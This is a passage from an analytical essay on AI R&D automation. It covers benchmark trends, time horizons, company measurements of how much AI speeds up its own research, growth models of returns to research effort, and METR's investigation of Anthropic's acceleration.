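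Saturation also makes frontier models harder to measure, because few tests still distinguish the best ones. This is probably one reason the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index is 6.4 points wide, twice as wide as o3's in April 2025.

High benchmark scores can also fail to reflect what users care about. In December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, was more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is only one user's view, but such a model could easily count as pure progress on an index of benchmark scores.

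### What a slowdown would look like

Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027 on, and Epoch AI's index can be used to test this. If the frontier stays on its trend, it will be at about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new leader. If progress then halved to 7 points a year, the best models would fall below the trend's prediction interval after about eight months, in late summer 2027. A new leader scoring below about 172 in mid-2027 would already be a warning sign. A single disappointing release from one company or a flat score on a saturated test would not be.

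A slowdown in the time horizon would take longer to confirm. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach 320 hours after a year of doubling every four months, but about 130 hours if it returned to doubling every seven months. METR could detect that difference by measuring both years' models on the same tasks, but it would need tasks that take people up to eight working weeks, with reliable estimates of their length. Without such tasks, the measured horizon could stop rising because the tasks ran out, and a real slowdown at the same time would be very hard to recognise.

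## Superhuman AI research ability and how close systems are

The third premise is that superhuman research ability depends on core capabilities such as reasoning and keeping to a long task. A system that can finish eight-week programming jobs might still be a poor researcher if it can't tell which jobs are worth doing. The premise is hard to test partly because people use "automating AI research" for several achievements that could come years apart.

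### What each milestone requires

OpenAI sorts its agents' work into the six phases from Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D*: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Four parts of the research process are enough to tell the milestones apart. Engineering means writing code and building datasets and test environments. Running experiments means launching training runs and dealing with whatever breaks. Choosing questions includes deciding how much compute an idea deserves. Judging results means working out whether a finding is real and whether it matters.

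In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

An automated coder can take over the programming work of an AI company. It has to be better at engineering than the intern, because it must also do the programming jobs at which the intern fails, but it doesn't have to help decide what to research. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat the best people at all four parts.

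Full automation means that AI does all four parts without human involvement. This definition sets no standard of quality, so a company could fully automate its research with systems that are worse than its best people but much faster. A company could also have a superhuman AI researcher and still keep people in charge. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, which falls short of full automation.

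| Milestone | Engineering | Running experiments | Choosing questions | Judging results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Well-defined tasks | Well-defined tasks | People | People |
| Automated coder | All programming | The programming involved | People | Whether the code works |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Better than the best people | Better than the best people | Better than the best people | Better than the best people |
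| Full automation | AI alone, at any quality | AI alone, at any quality | AI alone, at any quality | AI alone, at any quality |

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines its levels by how much an AI system speeds up research labour once people have had perhaps six months to integrate it. A system with mediocre judgment could therefore reach a high level if it did enough of the other research work.

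### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). The index rates research and engineering work on another Epoch AI scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

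Claude can lead a task without helping choose the research question, since the person who writes the high-level prompt has usually chosen it already. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require a system to identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level.

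Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If Claude consistently overrates its own contribution, the 26% is too high, but that alone would not produce such a steep rise.

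The threshold between AL3 and AL4 is another reason for caution. If many tasks were already just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of the work to that level. The index can therefore jump while the underlying ability grows steadily, as benchmark scores do in the middle of their range.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI measures how often coding agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. For its September post, it used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded uncertain ones. In its November 2026 update, OpenAI reported that the success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October, while the rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled.

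The rates differ widely by type of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian summary of the post, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents succeed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
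| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These figures don't fit the common expectation that AI will master programming before everything else. The programming tasks may be longer, however, and success at analysis means completing a requested analysis, which is easier than deciding whether its result matters. Still, a system that fails at three quarters of the tasks in one area of programming is not yet an automated coder.

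OpenAI also asked researchers where the core ideas behind its latest models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

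Some of the researchers said that agents lack "research taste" and that their work needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. These are company employees' impressions, but they suggest that AI had begun to contribute ideas in at least one area.

Staff value the agents highly despite the failures. In one poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. When asked separately about compute, they said they would give up a median of 30%. An agent that fails half the time can be worth this much if its failures do little harm and the researcher can spot them quickly.

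### Benchmarks and real work

Naam argues that OpenAI's figures undermine forecasts based on benchmarks. In his September essay, which came after OpenAI published its first monthly success rates, he had already listed the difficulty of real research among his reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. Google then released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and OpenAI updated its data in November.

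In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. His estimate for agents at OpenAI is about 16 minutes, which includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also converts scores on Epoch AI's index into 80% time horizons of roughly six to nine hours, which are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

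Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure tasks. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and METR recognised that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take an OpenAI researcher one hour. If horizons double every four months, the uncorrected gap is equivalent to about 20 months of progress. After a full tenfold correction, the horizons on real work would still be three or four times shorter than METR's, which is equivalent to seven or eight months. The right figure is uncertain, partly because OpenAI estimated its task lengths, while METR timed people on most of its tasks.

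Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its current size, since a constant gap only delays each milestone by a fixed time. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's curve needs only two points, and OpenAI gives success rates for two ranges of task length in both March and October. If tasks in each range take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the curve gives these horizons:

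| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |

The 50% horizon is far below the roughly 40 hours estimated from benchmarks, but it grew almost as fast as the benchmark figure. The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says. The 80% estimates are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

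Failures that have nothing to do with task length could explain some of this difference. Suppose a tenth of all requests are impossible for anyone. An agent then has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, these impossible requests shorten the 80% horizon by about two thirds but the 50% horizon by less than a third. Such failures also matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of all failures. Naam adjusts for them, but the right size for the adjustment is uncertain.

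The choice of tasks can bias the trend in either direction. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. Others may have learned which tasks agents can't do and stopped assigning them, which raises it. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

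Human help tends to make agents look more capable than they are. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. METR's agents work alone, so counting assisted successes would understate the gap between benchmarks and real work.

The data also cover only four months, from June to October, in which the horizon would double just once at the benchmark rate. Near an 80% success rate, an error of three percentage points changes the horizon on the October curve by about a third. OpenAI updated its methods between the two posts, and Google's single chart can't be used to measure growth.

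Naam's claim that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do reliably inside an AI company is therefore well supported. His claim that the gap keeps widening is plausible for work that demands high reliability, but the record is too short to confirm it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests other measures companies could track, such as how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes to capital.

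The dispute matters for projections of when AI will automate research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Pachocki and Clark, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates several-month research projects by mid-2028. If those extrapolations rest on benchmarks, they will be too optimistic unless performance on real work improves as quickly as benchmark scores.

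### Research without an answer key

OpenAI's figures come from tasks that researchers had already chosen and described. In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days to answer them, with thousands of dollars to spend on computing and model use. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's account, calls this a "shadow evaluation". Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

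The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings, but the original authors unambiguously rejected both papers. The team spent over a hundred hours studying the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but quickly abandoned them after tests on low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

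The agents also used AI tools to review their own drafts, and these reviews included many of the objections the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both runs ended with hours to spare and more than half of the model-usage budget unspent.

The agents could propose a good question and often recognise a flaw, but they drew the wrong conclusion from a weak test and didn't revisit it. This failure partly supports Ruthenis's doubt that models with better benchmark scores will also stay on target in unfamiliar work. Some other failures, such as leaving the budget unspent, may be easier to fix with better training or a better agent harness.

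Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result, so the problem was not limited to one company's model. Both models have since had more capable successors.

In its November 2026 update, METR tested models' judgment on smaller tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did.

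According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Either way, models had improved at the task but had not yet produced an evaluation METR would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

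Evidence from Anthropic suggests faster improvement on smaller decisions. gentic.news reports a comparison of models' and people's choices of next steps during research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and 64% in April 2026 (Mythos Preview). Choosing the next step in a project is much easier than deciding whether the project is worth six months of work, but a researcher chooses next steps many times a week. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

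Progress has been much clearer on research tasks with a known answer. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Much original work requires reproducing results, but it also requires choosing a question worth studying, which CORE-Bench doesn't test.

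### Whether trial and error can replace judgment

Even people with good judgment have many ideas that fail. AI might make up for having worse ideas by testing more of them, if it can do so cheaply enough. METR has tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. Contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

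METR had six models try to improve on a March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. At the human rate, that budget would have produced an improvement of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while apparent gains by the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR calls the budget at which people and AI achieve equal improvements the expenditure horizon. The highest estimate for any model was $3,300, below which AI achieved more than people for the same money.

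The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. The human cost is very uncertain. If improvements had become more expensive by March 2026, an average over earlier ones would make the agents look worse than they were. But the task's precise, automatic score should suit trial and error, and extra spending still didn't make up for people's better ideas.

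As a hypothetical example, suppose one in five of a person's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. Thinking of an idea and setting up a test costs $1,000 with a person and $10 with an agent, and each test also needs some compute.

| Compute per test | Cost of one success, person | Cost of one success, agent |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,050 | $1,000 |
| $100 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| $10,000 | $55,000 | $500,500 |

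The agent's cheap labour makes it cheaper than the person when a test costs less than $100, but when tests are expensive, it spends too much money testing bad ideas. Better judgment would make the agent more useful even if its judgment were still much worse than the person's. If one in ten of its ideas worked, it would be cheaper than the person for any test that cost less than $980.

Cheap tests can also give wrong answers. Suppose that 5% of bad ideas pass the test by luck. For each idea that really works, the person would also get 0.2 false successes, and the agent about 2.5. Most of the agent's apparent discoveries would be false, like the gains of the two older models in METR's contest. Repeating the test can remove most of the false successes if the errors are independent each time. Repetition doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing, so judging results becomes more important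 as agents try more ideas.

In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI systems improved other models by working on faults that public benchmarks could measure, which shows how far search can go with good tests. Successful searches might also improve judgment. An AI company could use its records of many past experiments and their outcomes to train models to predict which ideas will work. This would turn part of a judgment task into one that a program can grade. It would work better for ideas that resemble earlier ones than for a new direction whose value takes years to become clear.

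The third premise is therefore too simple. AI agents have improved quickly at engineering and running experiments while their judgment has lagged, and the definition of an automated coder doesn't require the two to improve together. A superhuman AI researcher does need judgment by definition, and the rejected papers suggest that current agents are weak at the backtracking a long project requires. But their judgment has been improving too, even though it lags behind their programming.

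Trial and error is least able to replace judgment in the most expensive decisions. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that no company can afford 50 full-sized runs to find one that works. An AI system could use small experiments instead if they reliably predicted what works at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, but Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

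## Returns to research effort once AI does the research

In most fields, researchers make the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed more and more research labour to keep advancing at the same rate. AI researchers have the same problem, and automating their work doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. If nothing else changed, automation would speed up progress only for a short time.

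But unlike crop research, AI research also improves the researchers, because better AI software lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it already has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this could keep speeding up progress without new hardware. The answer depends mostly on *r*, the returns to research effort.

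### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study innovation often use a formula of this kind:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing. *R* is research input, and *θ* is a scaling constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, each doubling of *A* halves its growth rate. The ratio *λ* / *β* is called *r*.

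While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If *R* grows at a steady rate, *A* settles into doubling *r* times for each doubling of *R*. With an *r* of 1.4 and a staff that doubles every two years, efficiency doubles about every 17 months, and that pace never increases.

Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the formula becomes:

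growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Every improvement speeds up the next one if *r* is above 1, meaning *λ* is larger than *β*, and slows it down if *r* is below 1. The table shows what happens when *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, Forethought's rough estimate of the pace in early 2025.

| *r* | Growth rate after one doubling of *A* | After ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
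|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.87 | × 0.25 | 10 years |
| 1 | × 1 | × 1 | 5 years |
| 1.4 | × 1.32 | × 16 | 1.9 years |

Even in the first row, efficiency grows a thousandfold in ten years with no additional chips. All three rows assume diminishing returns (*β* = 1), so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself show that progress will slow.

The threshold at 1 also matters less than it seems to, because full automation would begin with a jump in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 for a day's research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people. Even if the jump made progress only ten times as fast, with an *r* of 0.8 efficiency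 would have to improve 100,000-fold before progress slowed to its pace before automation, which would take about three years.

### Estimates of *r*

The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI and measured research labour by the number of people who published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1.

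Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out the initial jump in the number of researchers, which would speed up progress, and any shortage of compute or data, which would slow it.

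Small differences in *r* change this result enormously. The next table repeats the calculation with *β* set to 1.

| *r* | Efficiency gain needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 10^20-fold | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 100,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1.4 | 320-fold | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 13-fold | 9 months |

A 13-fold gain in efficiency is much easier to imagine than a 10^20-fold gain. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. If *r* is only slightly above 1, the improvements may run out before progress gets much faster.

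The average *λ* of 1.40 is also hard to take literally. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from the growing amount of compute they had during the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* too high for a world in which compute grows slowly. Even if *r* is right, an error in *λ* changes the timing, because the speed-up depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*. With the same *r* but a *λ* of 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

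Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates ignore gains from the later stages of training and from better tools for agents. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, although many mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher can. Counting authors could distort the result in either direction, depending on which neighbouring fields the count includes.

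Forethought reached a similar conclusion by comparing the pace of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. For language models, it cites the estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight months, and an informal estimate that the amount of text a dollar buys at a given quality has doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. It also cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, in which nearly half of the classes had hardly improved in decades. So some problems run out of better methods, but language models show no sign of this yet. The available estimates favour an *r* above 1, but the margin is small enough that a serious error in the data could erase it.

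### Compute, time and the work left to people

Even with a high *r*, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a test is only informative if it uses at least 1% as much computing as a frontier training run. A company can then run at most 100 tests with the computing needed for one frontier run, whether it has a thousand researchers or ten million. Better software doesn't raise that limit, because it makes the frontier run more powerful by the same factor as the test. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Wu, whose limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion under this condition.

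But tests may not have to grow with frontier models. If tests of a fixed size are enough, better software reduces the compute each one needs, so the company can run more of them. Automated researchers might also get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, or find improvements that need no experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

In an intermediate case, research input is the geometric mean of AI labour and experimental compute, and compute is fixed. A hundredfold increase in labour then raises research input only tenfold, and *r* has to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 2. An estimate that isolated labour's contribution would already include this effect, but the existing estimates come from years in which labour and compute grew together.

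Another objection is that some research has to happen in order. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a million researchers can't finish sooner than one. Economists have tested these growth models at growth rates of a few percent a year, so the models may fail for a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a year or two. AI researchers can be faster as well as more numerous, which speeds up thinking and writing code, but they still have to wait for an experiment that takes a week.

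Long training runs are the most obvious source of delay, and they would slow the loop without necessarily stopping it. A company that needs three months to train each new model can produce only four generations a year, however good its researchers are. It could keep training one model instead of starting again, or use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Shortening the runs leaves less of those gains for capability. If a company divides a tenfold efficiency gain evenly between speed and capability, a 90-day run shrinks to 28 days, but the new model gets about three times the effective compute instead of ten.

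The last objection is about tasks that AI cannot do. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research is at most ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which automating both software and hardware research quickly enough overcomes such bottlenecks. The human share has to keep shrinking for the limit to keep rising, and a fall from 10% to 5% raises it from tenfold to twentyfold. But nobody has good data on which tasks AI will remain unable to do, or for how long.

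Thomas Kwa of METR considers what an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges into its software implies for researchers' output. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, and that work were a strict bottleneck, they would never produce more than twice as much code. So either the other work has sped up too, or much of the new code adds little. Another commenter describes the second possibility, in which a team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often. Kwa stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree.

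### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far AI has sped up AI research comes from METR's investigation, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

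Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on agents and records of which employees had contributed to progress. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of the team disagreed. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, says METR finds a marked acceleration surprising because, with diminishing returns and a dependence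 on compute, it would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input.

The main measurement is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR does not attribute to faster growth in training compute. If algorithms accounted for 60 to 80% of the earlier progress and the contribution of compute stayed the same, progress in algorithms must have sped up to between 2.1 and 2.5 times its old rate.

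The estimate of 1.9 is fairly fragile. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is catching up.

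An index's results also depend on which tests it includes. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while advances in mathematics affect Epoch AI's more. He thinks Anthropic's is the better one for spotting a feedback loop, but neither index is a good measure of research judgment.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

According to Infobae, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs, so they would presumably give AI a smaller share.

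Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Even if the individual gains are real, their effect on the company may be modest. If AI made just over half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast.

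METR had reasons to distrust such answers before it went to Anthropic. Respondents to an earlier METR survey (METR, 2026) thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the size and framing of the company's staff survey.

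### Released models, internal models and redactions

Anthropic's published figures are somewhat lower than METR's. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model. In the card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it also included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October 2026.

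These internal models are the main evidence that a single jump at Claude Mythos doesn't explain the whole record. But three models from a few months are weak evidence of a trend, and outsiders can't test any of them. The comparison is also fair only if METR dates old and new models the same way. Companies have always had stronger models in development than on sale, so including unreleased models only for the recent period would make recent progress look steeper than it was.

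Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2x. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2x. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

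METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is statistically meaningless, but 2 also matters to Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

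Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on them, but not the redacted evidence.

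The redactions matter most for the objections about bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, the shortage of compute for experiments is not yet severe at Anthropic. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also says that its view changed several times during the investigation and that it isn't confident in the result.

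### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't mean that AI research could keep accelerating by itself. Suppose AI doubles the rate of progress once, and the company then stops adding people, chips and AI help. With a *β* of 1, the rate falls back to its old level once efficiency has doubled. To sustain the faster pace, AI's contribution has to keep growing as ideas get harder to find. At Anthropic, people and compute also contributed, and staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant and seldom makes important advances alone.

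In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could accelerate its own progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, drawing on that work, say that productivity gains have not reached that threshold but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam sounds far more sceptical, claiming that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

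In the model, if *r* is 1.4, a 10% gain in software efficiency has to raise research input by about 7% for progress to keep its pace without outside help. Under full automation, the gain would raise research input by 10%, which is more than enough. If people still do so much of the work that it raises research input by only 1%, the loop is seven times too weak, near the middle of Naam's range. So Naam could be right about the present loop, and Chan and colleagues could be right about the loop after full automation.

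They would still disagree about how close the loop is to sustaining itself, and METR's doubling can't settle that, because it doesn't isolate what AI would contribute if headcount and compute stopped growing. Chan and colleagues say better estimates require data on how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They want governments to consider making companies report these figures, which companies now publish only in part, if at all.

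## How slower progress would shift the forecasts

Forecasting when AI will automate research requires estimating how much progress remains and how fast AI is improving. Slowing returns affect only the speed, and the delay they cause depends on when the slowdown begins and how much progress remains at that point.

### From doubling times to dates

The best available starting point is the 50% time horizon that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, one working week or about 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long, so the horizon has to double 5.6 times to reach a working year. The table uses the recent doubling time, the long-run one and a slower one.

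| Months per doubling | Time needed | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 20 months | Spring 2028 |
| 7 | 40 months | Start of 2030 |
| 12 | 68 months | Spring 2032 |

If the true starting point is 20 hours, each date moves back by one doubling time, which is less than four months in the first row but a year in the last.

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If progress slows in 2027, as Ord expects, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 7 months at the start of that year, the one-year horizon arrives in August 2029, about 15 months later than on the fast trend. If the same change comes at the start of 2028, the delay is only about four months, because most of the doublings will already have happened.

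An AI system with a one-year horizon on a benchmark may still fall well short of a superhuman AI researcher. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares a month-long benchmark task to the first project a company gives a new employee, which requires little knowledge of earlier work. The system also fails half the time at its 50% horizon. If its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, reaching one year at 80% would take two more doublings, or seven months at the recent pace and 14 at the long-run pace.

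The choice of tasks can matter more than either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026. A one-year horizon is almost ten doublings from there and would arrive in late 2030 at five months per doubling, roughly the pace those success rates suggest. None of these horizons is a good measure of judgment, which a superhuman AI researcher needs by definition.

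### If compute grows more slowly

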